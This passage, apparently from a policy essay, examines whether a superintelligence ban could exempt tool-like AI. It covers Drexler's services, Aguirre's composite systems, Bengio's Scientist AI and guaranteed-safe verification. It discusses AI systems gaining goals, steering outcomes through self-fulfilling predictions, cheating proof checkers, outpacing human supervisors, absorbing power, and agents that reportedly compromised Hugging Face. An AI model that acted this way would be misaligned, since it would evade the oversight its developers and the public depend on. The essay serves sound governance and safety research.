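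Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, as a tool does, and can act whenever acting helps, so with enough data and a long enough view it should never do worse. The proof concerns only performance and does not establish how large the advantage is. An agent that is free to act can also do harm that a tool cannot. Gwern acknowledges drawbacks, including that agents are harder to implement and sometimes need much more computation to train.

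The larger problem is that Gwern uses "action" very broadly. He counts the attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, as a form of agency. The networks behind AlphaFold use attention, so by this standard a program that predicts protein shapes is partly an agent. Nobody in the 2025 debate uses "agent" in this sense. Choosing which pixels to process does not affect anything outside the computer, whereas searching the web, ordering a chemical or sending an email does. Even AlphaGo's self-play took place on a simulated board. So a developer could get many of the gains Gwern describes without giving the finished product any freedom to act in the world.

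The performance lost to a rule against outside action would depend on the task. Mathematics and games provide quick feedback inside a computer, but biology often requires physical experiments, and a system that runs its own laboratory can choose the next experiment without waiting for a scientist. Medicine and science, the uses FLI mentions most often, are therefore among those where such a rule might reduce performance the most.

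Agency may also appear in a system without anyone designing it, which is a further difficulty for the exemption. Gwern writes that he thought of this as mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the stronger claim that AIs tend to become more driven as companies train them to be more effective, so engineers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them. This would be a serious problem for any definition of tools that relied on the developer's intentions. Because the claim is about what training produces, it needs experiments more than further theory.

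Gwern questions whether Google Maps is a tool. Google presumably tests changes to the app on its users to increase usage, and it collects data on traffic that its own advice has altered. Google and the app together act on the world and adjust to the results, although each driver sees only a suggestion. Google Maps is a tool under Karnofsky's definition, which applies to one program answering one question. A regulator concerned about effects on whole cities would also have to examine how the company uses the program.

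*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers and rejects restricting agents while promoting useful language-model tools. The worry is that people will make agents anyway, and that those agents could immediately use the planning ability accumulated in passive models. The post suggests that it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down passive planners, so that influential agents arrive before this ability grows too large. This conclusion assumes that restrictions will fail. If they hold, the accumulated planning ability does no harm. But if a ban lasted for years and then collapsed, progress could then be very rapid, because the tools developed in the meantime would supply much of what an agent needs.

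### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than a single superhuman agent or tool. Each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general agent could, including developing new services. Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, called the result comprehensive AI services.

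Drexler's main example is translation. A translator takes in one text, produces another, and is then finished. It would benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, since texts mention all of these. Drexler argues that if developers optimize it for quality and efficiency, it will spend its computation on translating, because anything else would waste resources. Seeking power, for example, would make it slower and no better at its job. Great knowledge therefore need not make a system pursue plans of its own. This is a direct reply to the idea that a very intelligent machine would naturally seek power.

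He also distinguishes learning from competence. In people the two go together, but developers can train a system on the pooled experience of many machines and then release a fixed version that no longer learns. A self-driving car can use what a million other cars encountered without being able to redesign itself. Regulators would find a fixed version much easier to test than a system that keeps changing.

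Drexler argues that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research, because AI research consists of human tasks. One service might search for better network designs, another might design chips and a third might write tests. None of them needs to be a general agent that rewrites its own code. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a summary of Drexler's report, Shah (2019) points out that AI could therefore surpass human capabilities before anyone had built a general agent.

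Bostrom had already objected to replacing general intelligence with specialized software. He argued that a modern economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write a program for each, and that some tasks would change before the project was finished. Drexler answers with a service that develops new services. This meets the objection, but only by making the development process general. Drexler accepts this because he regards general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities. He denies only that it has to reside in an agent.

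He answers the economic objection by arguing that competition affects some decisions more than others. On battlefields and in markets, the need to react quickly can justify giving AI control over tactics despite the risks. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, but speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice, so there is less reason to give up control. This usefully limits Gwern's argument, but less so if rivals also speed up their strategic decisions, or if thousands of small automated decisions add up to a strategy that nobody chose.

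Drexler warned that services could empower criminals, help people develop dangerous agents, and bring ordinary risks such as accidents and economic disruption sooner than expected. Scott Alexander took the proposal seriously but also worried about misuse, according to a summary of Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*. Another critique, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, argues that anyone who can build well-behaved systems from tools could probably use the same methods to build badly behaved agents. It also quotes Drexler's response to worries about agents, that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

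The examples in Drexler's 2019 report suggest separate systems for separate tasks, but a month later OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, and companies now build many services on a few general language models. A legal adviser and a programming assistant may run on the same model with different instructions. Drexler has since maintained that his abstract description still fits, although he had not anticipated language models. It fits the products reasonably well, but for a law it matters that the limits of such a service lie in the software around the model, where a customer or a thief might remove them. A general model instructed to translate might have a hidden ability to write computer viruses, which a system trained only to translate would lack.

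### From services to composite systems

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre cites Drexler when he recommends joining AI and ordinary software into composite systems. Some components could be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI, and people could follow how the parts worked together. He admits that the parts might communicate more efficiently in a form people cannot read, but says human understanding should take priority. He also accepts that such systems might take more engineering effort than one enormous network. He thinks limits on computation would make the safer design the more practical one.

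Aguirre adopts Drexler's architecture but not the rest of his model. Drexler expected services to become superintelligent, and thought basic AI research could become fast and recursive with relatively little human guidance, as long as people managed the applications carefully. A collection of narrow services that included Drexler's service for improving AI would still be a case of the recursive self-improvement that Aguirre wants every country to halt.

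The two also disagree about where the danger lies. Drexler thinks the problem of what advanced AI might choose to do is relatively tractable, and puts more emphasis on what people might choose to do with it. Aguirre lists among the threats of superintelligence that machines could "form aggregates" larger and more effective than any group of people, yet elsewhere in the same essay he recommends combining AI systems. These passages are consistent only if the combined system stays under control or well below superhuman ability. Assessing each component separately against a definition of tools would check neither condition.

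### A hundred narrow services

Suppose a hundred companies each build one narrow service, such as proving theorems, writing contracts or diagnosing illnesses. Each service is better than any human at its own task and useless at the others. Together they significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Is the collection a prohibited superintelligence or a permitted set of tools?

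The argument for prohibiting a superintelligence made of several models is that the Statement defines superintelligence by what AI can do and does not require a single model. A customer cannot tell whether one network or a hundred produced an answer. Even within one model, the boundary between one network and many is unclear. Gwern mentions "mixture of experts" designs, in which a model sends each input to some of its many specialized parts. If splitting a system into parts exempted it from the ban, any company could legally build a superintelligence by adding a program to route requests among the parts.

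The argument for permission is that people don't normally treat a collection of separate products as one machine. A university can answer more questions than any of its professors, but it is not a superhuman professor. None of the hundred services can plan beyond its own task, so an engineer who inspected them one at a time would find nothing like the systems the signatories feared. Banning the collection would also make it unclear whom to punish, since each company developed only a harmless tool and the hundredth would be no more to blame than the first.

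Whether the hundred services together outperform humans at "essentially all" tasks depends largely on who coordinates them. A large project requires somebody to divide up the work, choose the right service for each part, notice mistakes and decide when the result is good enough, and these are cognitive tasks too. If people do them, the software does not outperform humans at running the project. Since most valuable work involves some coordination, the software arguably does not outperform humans at "essentially all" tasks either. If one of the services does the coordinating, this argument no longer applies.

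Coordination is also harder than the example suggests. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each service succeeds at its step 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. The project will then succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). A collection of superhuman specialists could therefore do worse than a competent human team that catches its own errors. A regulator would have to test the combined system, because its ability cannot be inferred by adding up the abilities of its parts.

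An automatically coordinated collection is better classed as a superintelligence under the Statement's wording, provided that it performed as well as the example supposes. A catalogue of separate programs that people choose from probably would not be one. The case in between is awkward because, if most tasks fit into one service, a person might only have to select the right program from a menu, and it would be odd for a ban on superintelligence to depend on that one click.

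Under this reading, the companies could go on selling their services, but the firm that joined those services with a coordinator would break the law by developing a superintelligence, even if it had trained no model itself. The firm would be doing what Aguirre recommends until the composite became too capable. By his count, a composite that was general and intelligent but waited for requests would have only two of the three properties, so it could remain a tool at a level of performance that the Statement forbids.

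Under the exemption, a set of legal tools can become an illegal system when somebody writes the missing piece of software, even if none of the tools changes. The same can happen when the last weak service improves. Drafters could require anyone who combines powerful services to register and test the combination, but they would also have to decide how to treat an office worker who connects a dozen programs on a laptop.

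### Limited planners and pure oracles

Aguirre concedes that raising one of his three properties tends to raise the others, and this applies to single systems as well. Driving a car, for example, is nominally a narrow task, and he notes in Keep The Future Human that fairly small AI systems can do it with fair reliability. But traffic safety requires much higher reliability, which takes extensive knowledge of the world, such as what a ball rolling into the street may mean, so developers who only want a better driver end up building a more general system.

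Drexler's example of a translator suggests that a system with broad knowledge need not be dangerous, because it can still do just one job. That is plausible for the finished product, but a regulator also has to consider how easily somebody could use that knowledge for another purpose. This becomes easier as the system becomes more general.

Aguirre offers two remedies in a footnote. Developers could train "myopic" systems with deliberately restricted planning ability, or concentrate on pure oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Bengio's Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts without acting, develops the second idea much further.

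Restricting a system's ability to plan would make it harder to turn into an agent, but a harness could restore some of that ability. If a model can plan only ten minutes ahead, a programmer can store a longer plan elsewhere and ask the model for one ten-minute step at a time. A person or another program would have to write the longer plan, so the restriction would work best against customers who lack that skill and poorly against a well-funded laboratory. It would also make the model less useful for legitimate work that requires thinking years ahead, such as designing a clinical trial.

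People can get advice from a pure oracle by phrasing their request as a prediction. A model might refuse to answer "What should I make next?" but tell a user what an experienced chemist would make next. If it refused both questions, it would be much less useful to honest chemists. An oracle that only reported which molecules bind to a given protein could avoid this problem because its answers would be factual and narrow. Pure oracles are thus easiest to build when their scope is narrow, but Aguirre was concerned with systems that are both general and highly capable.

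He is fairly cautious about his own proposal. He answers the question of whether people can manage tools this powerful with "a clear...maybe". He thinks they probably can if the tools remain comparable to the most advanced systems of March 2025, which were considerably weaker than those of late 2026. He also describes the language models of that time as in a sweet spot, smart enough to understand what people want but not smart enough "to plan elaborate deceptions". If he is right, those models were manageable partly because their abilities were limited, and more capable tools would lose that protection.

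### Control Inversion

Aguirre's later essay *Control Inversion* (2025) argues against building a superintelligence and trying to control it as a tool, because superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who built them. He had already made the core of this argument in *Keep the Future Human*. A general, autonomous system far more capable than people would have strong incentives to improve itself further, and nobody could understand or predict it well enough to direct it. "Such AI will not grant power to humans", Aguirre wrote. Instead, people would hand power to the AI or it would take it.

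Aguirre says that many of the risks would remain even if developers solved the alignment problem, because superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and handle vastly more information. Suppose an aligned system works 100 times as fast as its human supervisors, and they take a week to review an important decision. For the system, that week is equivalent to almost two years for a person. The supervisors could insist on reviewing everything and lose most of the benefit, or they could approve decisions they had not understood, which would leave them formally in charge while the system in effect made the decisions.

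This takes Gwern's point about human reviewers to its limit, and it gives the Statement's capability threshold a rationale that Karnofsky's definition lacks. If people lose control because they cannot keep up, leaving out the instruction to execute will not restore it. Users of a superhuman oracle would often have to trust its reports, but they could read each one and would have time to stop before acting on it. People supervising a fast agent might not have that time. *Control Inversion* is therefore a stronger argument against superintelligent agents than against superintelligent oracles, although the Statement would ban both.

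The argument also applies to some extent below the threshold. A coding agent as skilled as an ordinary programmer can produce more code in an afternoon than its user can read in a week, so a user who wanted to stay as closely involved as Aguirre requires could not review all of it.

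## Experiments on tool-like design and on turning models into agents

Engineers can test some of these theoretical claims by building systems. A highly capable system with no goals of its own, or one whose makers could prove that people controlled it, would give legislators a working example of a powerful tool. But if programmers can easily turn passive models into agents, as Gwern's argument suggests, an exemption for passive models would also allow most of what an agent needs. So far, the evidence that models can become agents is much stronger than the evidence that anyone can build a powerful system without goals.

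### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI as a system that learns to explain the world instead of acting on it or pleasing people. The paper proposes using it as a tool for human scientists, as a guardrail that checks what agents propose to do, and as a safer way to develop superintelligence. The last use fits the comment Bengio published with the Statement, but not FLI's usual message that tools are a substitute for superintelligence.

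LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, published a more detailed design a year later in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper attributes unwanted goals to two features of ordinary training: language models imitate human text, which is full of human drives such as self-preservation, and developers then reward them for answers that people like.

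To avoid the first problem, software would relabel the training text. If an author writes on a web page that a drug cures migraine, the system would record only who made the claim and when. Direct measurements, completed computations and proofs would count as facts. Whether the drug works would be an unknown for the system to estimate, so in principle it could learn from a liar's statements without learning to lie.

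A neural network called the Predictor would then estimate the probability that a statement *y* is true in a context *x*. Its target is the Bayesian posterior *P*(*y* | *x*, *D*), the probability that follows from the starting assumptions and the dataset *D*. For harder questions, a second component would propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor would evaluate each one, and people could read them.

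Ordinary code would decide whether to release an answer. It would use the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer, then compare the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the probability is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so code with a limit of 2.3 or lower would withhold the answer. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe. In medicine this is often false, because a patient can die without a diagnosis. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

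To address the second problem, they propose a rule called consequence invariance, under which developers may not train the Predictor by rewarding it for what happens after people receive its predictions. An election forecast, for example, can change how people vote. If developers rewarded forecasts that later came true, they would also reward forecasts that came true by swinging the election. Under the rule, developers could add the result to the dataset for a later training run as an ordinary observation, but they could not use it to choose between versions of the current Predictor.

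The 2026 paper illustrates the rule with a number that moves up or down at random, where predicting a rise makes a rise more likely. Many predictions would be self-fulfilling, so a Predictor with a preference could use them to steer the number. Consequence invariance makes the Predictor treat mirror-image situations alike, so it cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues note this exception and add that the protection generally depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has.

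### The argument that a dangerous Predictor is unlikely

The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose randomly initialized Predictors are sorted into groups with similar amounts of error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. In a hypothetical case where *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is simple algebra if one accepts that *C* has a limit, so its practical value depends on their reasons for thinking that *R* and *C* are small.

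They expect *R* to be small because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan needed 20 particular underestimates of risk, and each had an independent 10% chance of occurring, all 20 would occur together once in 10^20 cases. But errors in a neural network can share a cause. One false belief about chemistry might lower all 20 risk estimates at once, and the calculation would then be far too optimistic. Bengio and colleagues reply that training never rewards the dangerous pattern, so it could become common only by accident. That is plausible, but it needs testing in a trained network. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the paper proposes experiments to test it.

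The argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or agents that include a Predictor. There is also no finished algorithm for relabelling the text, and people still have to define the harm that the guardrail checks for. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition robust enough to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think a less perfect one will do because it affects only the guardrail and not what the Predictor learns.

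The most important omission for a tool exemption is the agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch and a Predictor that estimates the benefits and harms before the agent is allowed to act. The product as a whole is therefore not passive, even though the Predictor is. Without changing the Predictor, a less careful programmer could also leave out the guardrail, ask the Predictor which of a thousand plans would make the most money, and have another program carry out that plan.

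*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the proposal neglects what would happen if it succeeded and would run into the same alignment failures as agents. The post also expresses doubt that the method would work. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the Predictor to a network of theories that people can query, and stresses that it is not an assistant. If LawZero can build it, the Predictor would be a clearer example of a passive system than any chatbot on sale.

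### LawZero's results so far

LawZero has not published a test of a complete Scientist AI. The one experiment listed on LawZero's research page uses existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by masking some of the activity or adding noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but the experiment didn't test whether a powerful predictor can work without having goals.

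*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026. Its immediate aim was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. That month the chip maker Nvidia donated computing power to train and evaluate parts of the system at scale (LawZero, 2026). Canada and Germany later gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. A legislator who exempted powerful AI without goals would therefore be exempting something that nobody has yet shown to work. The first product would also mainly make agents safer, so its customers would be people who use agents.

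### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader research programme, which is meant to supply the kind of numerical guarantee that Aguirre asks for. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark are among its 17 authors. An automatic insulin pump shows how the programme would work.

1. Engineers build a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the pump, this includes how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar.
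2. They write a specification that states which effects are acceptable. It might require blood sugar to stay within a safe range with a probability of at least 99.999% a day.
3. A verifier checks the pump's controller against the specification, using the world model. If the controller passes, the verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, which other people can check.

The guarantee depends on getting the first two steps right. If the world model leaves out a fever that changes how the patient responds to insulin, the patient can be harmed even though the proof is valid. The specification may also omit something that matters. Engineers are familiar with these problems and can often manage them in a device with one job. The problems are much worse for a general-purpose assistant, whose world model would have to include almost everything its users might do.

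### From neural networks to verified code

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Tegmark proposes keeping the most powerful neural networks in the laboratory. People would use them to discover new algorithms, have AI write those algorithms as ordinary programs with proofs, and then run the programs instead of the networks. Tegmark says that if Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket to a space station, people would ask him to write the method as code and then verify it, rather than put him in the cockpit.

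This assumes that a network can express what it has learned as a program. Tegmark notes that cats can't write code, while people can write programs for a modest part of what they know. He conjectures that this share grows with intelligence. If he is right, the method would work best with networks close to superintelligence, the point at which the Statement would stop development. The conjecture may also fail for the tasks where networks are most useful. Programmers train networks to find tumours because nobody could write exact rules for what a tumour looks like. A program extracted from such a network could be easier to inspect, but a proof would still need an exact statement of what counts as a tumour.

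Tegmark's group has tested a different part of the plan, writing verified programs from exact instructions. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for having a language model write both a program and a proof that it meets its specification. One specification is for a program that adds two binary numbers. The output must contain only zeros and ones, and its value must equal the sum of the inputs.

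The researchers gave nine models the specifications and used a proof checker to verify their answers. A model that failed received the error messages and could try again, usually up to five attempts in total. They also checked for cheating, such as inserting a command that makes the checker accept a claim without proof. The results depended heavily on the proof language. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers that fill in much of the argument, while Lean, which mathematicians often use, generally needs more explicit steps.

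| Proof language | Tasks tested | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | About 2,300 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | About 2,200 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | About 2,400 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The last column is a fair measure of what the nine models could do together, because a programmer can try all nine and keep whichever answer passes the checker. This wastes computing power, but the checker rejects false proofs.

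Web Summit's AI-generated summary of Tegmark's Lisbon talk gives a higher success rate for vericoding, 96%. In the benchmark paper, however, 96% is the result on an easier test, in which models only had to complete the verification of 782 existing Dafny programs. This figure also counts success by any of the models, and the best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, managed 89%. Tegmark gives the correct figure for each task in the FAR.AI talk, so the mistake probably came from the summary. Progress on the easier task was still rapid, since the best result in June 2024 was 68%.

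Most of the vericoding tasks have solutions of fewer than 100 lines, and success fell as programs grew longer. For arithmetic with very large numbers, 48% of the Dafny tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with only 5% of the Verus tasks. The models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. Researchers have also begun to test larger projects. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses this benchmark alongside one in which models complete and repair Lean proofs within a whole software repository.

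Better models would not remove the problem of faulty specifications. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful answers, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original problem. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but didn't establish what people had intended. These tasks were short and had fairly clear purposes, whereas most programs in a hospital or a bank are longer and have less clear purposes.

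### Proofs about harm in the physical world

A program can be proven to add two numbers correctly no matter who uses it, but most of the harms that worry the Statement's signatories depend on people and circumstances. Tegmark says his collaborators are verifying the messaging app Signal, which would be a real gain in security. But even a perfectly verified messaging app would deliver a fraudster's message as reliably as any other, because preventing fraud is not part of delivering messages.

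*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI behaves in the physical world, because proofs are about symbols and apply to physical things only through approximate models. Dickson also argues that such guarantees would be hard to check. Anyone can run a proof checker, which according to Tegmark takes only 300 lines of Python. But to confirm that the assumptions of a physical proof are true, an inspector would have to examine the machine and its surroundings, and return later to check for changes.

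This is a strong objection to a guarantee that a general system will never cause serious harm. It matters less for limited claims that leave the uncertain part to people. For example, a laboratory could prove that a DNA synthesizer's software refuses every sequence on a list. That would rule out one kind of failure, though biologists could not prove that the list contains every dangerous sequence and would have to use their judgement.

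Bengio has come to doubt the specification step as well. In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues write that it appears impossible to formally state the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. Scientist AI therefore lets people describe harms in ordinary language, and the Predictor allows for several interpretations of what they wrote. This would cover more kinds of harm than a mathematical specification, but it would produce an estimate, not a proof. Tegmark's tools could have a real guarantee if their tasks were exactly defined, but the broader ones would have to rely on such estimates.

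### What a harness adds to a model

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a harness improves an unchanged model on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3% of the bugs when it received files chosen by a search program and had to write its fix in one go. The same model fixed 12.5% in a harness that let it open files, edit them and run tests.

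On a subset of 300 faults, the model fixed 2.7% in one go, 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with commands designed for it. So a little over half of the gain came from letting it act repeatedly with standard tools, which any competent programmer could arrange, and the rest came from the design of the commands.

In 2024 a company could have argued that GPT-4 Turbo qualified for Aguirre's safe harbour for passive systems, because even in a harness it failed seven times out of eight. Coding agents have since improved so much that this argument would not work for a leading model today.

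*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed prompting methods, tools, harnesses and similar improvements, some of which involved a little extra training, and compared their gains with the effect of more training. Most raised a model's score on the relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. With a gain equivalent to five times more computation, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would score like one trained at Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. The gains apply to particular tasks, so a harness isn't equivalent to five times more training in every respect.

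The harness can be simple. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from ARIA, the British government's agency for speculative research, describes Albert, an agent for discovering scientific laws. Albert repeats a "simple phased multi-agent loop" with three main roles. One makes first observations with laboratory tools, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a third chooses which hypothesis to test next. Albert's memory is a log of everything it has done and a store of what it has learned. A more elaborate system, The AI Scientist, uses existing models to take a research project from the first idea to a finished paper. One of its papers passed peer review at a conference workshop in 2025, according to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026).

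*NewtonBench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well models discover scientific laws and found that being able to run code could make the more capable ones worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for inferior answers. An agent can also finish a research project without doing it well, as the title *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) suggests. Neither problem makes an agent passive. An agent that runs experiments for a week with poor judgement is still acting without supervision, and it may be more dangerous than a competent one.

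### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games in which the player gets no instructions and must work out the rules by trying things. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. The model scored 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own context management features, which control what information stays available to a model during a long task.

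The 37-point difference came from software outside the model. A law capping scores on this test at 80% would have allowed Astra in one harness and forbidden it in the other. ARC Prize sensibly uses the standard harness to compare companies, since it keeps the conditions equal. A regulator who wanted to know how capable a model could become would need the higher score.

The comparison is weak evidence of how easily a passive model becomes an agent, because both harnesses were agentic, letting the model act, see the results and choose its next action. The SWE-agent study is better evidence, though its model is old, because it includes a condition in which the model could not act. OpenAI also designed the features behind Astra's higher score, so an outsider with access only to the model might not have matched that score.

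### What a rule should classify

If a harness can change both what a model does and how well it does it, a list of approved models is a poor way to define tools. Autonomy is a property of the product, meaning the model with its harness and permissions, so a legal test for tools should apply to the product. Anyone who adds a harness that makes a passive system autonomous would then be responsible for the new product, even if they had not trained any model.

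But a test applied only to products would miss systems that a laboratory runs internally, like the OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face. The model therefore needs its own limit, based on what it can do in the best harness available to the examiners. This limit is even more necessary for models that anyone can download, because their makers cannot control which harness people use.

The European Union's AI Act already separates models from systems, but its rules for the two do not fully match. As LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, the drafters first wrote rules for systems with a specific purpose. After ChatGPT appeared, they added rules for general models but did not adapt the definition of a serious incident, which still addresses only systems. A law on superintelligence could easily have a similar gap if an exemption for tools were added late in the drafting.

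Classifying by use is the least reliable option for general-purpose AI. It works better for special hazards, such as Aguirre's example of virology, and a regulator can reasonably impose fewer requirements on a product that only schedules appointments. But a promise to use a model only for medicine doesn't show what the same model could do in another harness. A medical chatbot could therefore qualify as a tool while the model inside it remained subject to the limits on potential agents.

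## Benefits and harms of the systems an exemption would keep

In the Keep The Future Human chapter on tools, Aguirre claims that tools can give people almost everything they want from AI and that their risks are probably manageable. Later results can partly test both claims. The first looks strong for transport and weather forecasting, where narrow systems already do much of what people hope for. It is harder to judge for research, because the most striking results of autumn 2026 came from general models, some working as agents.

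### Results from narrow systems

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. According to the centre, the AI model outperforms the physics-based one by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. It still starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state that the older methods produce. Forecasters can compare its predictions with the actual weather within days, so they can judge how far to trust it without a theory of how it works.

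Waymo's driverless taxis are narrow but autonomous. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, compared the taxis' crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo. The distance is also too short to compare deaths alone, since human drivers would cause fewer than one death over that distance at the average American rate.

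Progress in drug discovery is slower. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. In a 71-patient trial that Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and too short to show that the drug keeps people alive. Much of the remaining work is giving the drug to more patients and waiting, which a more intelligent machine could not speed up much.

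In basic biology, AlphaFold, which was built to predict protein shapes, has also helped researchers find new enzymes. Biologists usually look for them by searching databases for genetic sequences that resemble known ones, but this can miss distant relatives whose sequences have diverged but whose shapes remain similar. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, the Nobel laureate Jennifer Doudna and her colleagues combined AlphaFold2's predicted shapes with older software and found previously unidentified members of Cas13, a family of enzymes related to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes how her team also used AI to design a DNA-cutting enzyme that does not exist in nature. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from 128,000 genomes, can tell harmful from harmless variants of the breast cancer gene BRCA1 with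 more than 90% accuracy, according to laSexta's *Una IA entrenada con 128.000 especies permite diseñar genomas o predecir enfermedades*.

General models now do some of this work too. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, two versions of Anthropic's model Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first instructions. More than 20% of the designs worked, although the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. Anthropic expects that expert protein designers would get better results by guiding the model. This is close to Aguirre's recommendation. He writes that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI physicist, because there are human physicists who would make good use of better tools.

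### Mathematics from a general model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased general-purpose model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems and claimed to have solved at least 372, or roughly 9%. Experts had failed to solve some of them for decades. Four months earlier, the best model in an outside test of research-level mathematics got six or seven of ten questions basically right, according to Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026). The two success rates are not comparable because the ten questions were a different kind of sample.

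Nobody yet knows how many of the new results are correct. Only 127 of the solved problems came with machine-checked proofs in Lean. About 42% of the main results later had such proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because a sign error in one also invalidated the other two, and it revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, one of which had a checked proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

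A ban that spared only tools would probably not have prevented these results, if Aguirre's passive oracles count as tools. Nearly all of the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, with an average of about three hours' computation by ChatGPT Pro's standards, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. A system that answers a mathematician's question with text needs expert ability and a good deal of thinking time, but it does not need to act outside the computer. Like the expert chatbot, it would pass Aguirre's count but fail Tegmark's test.

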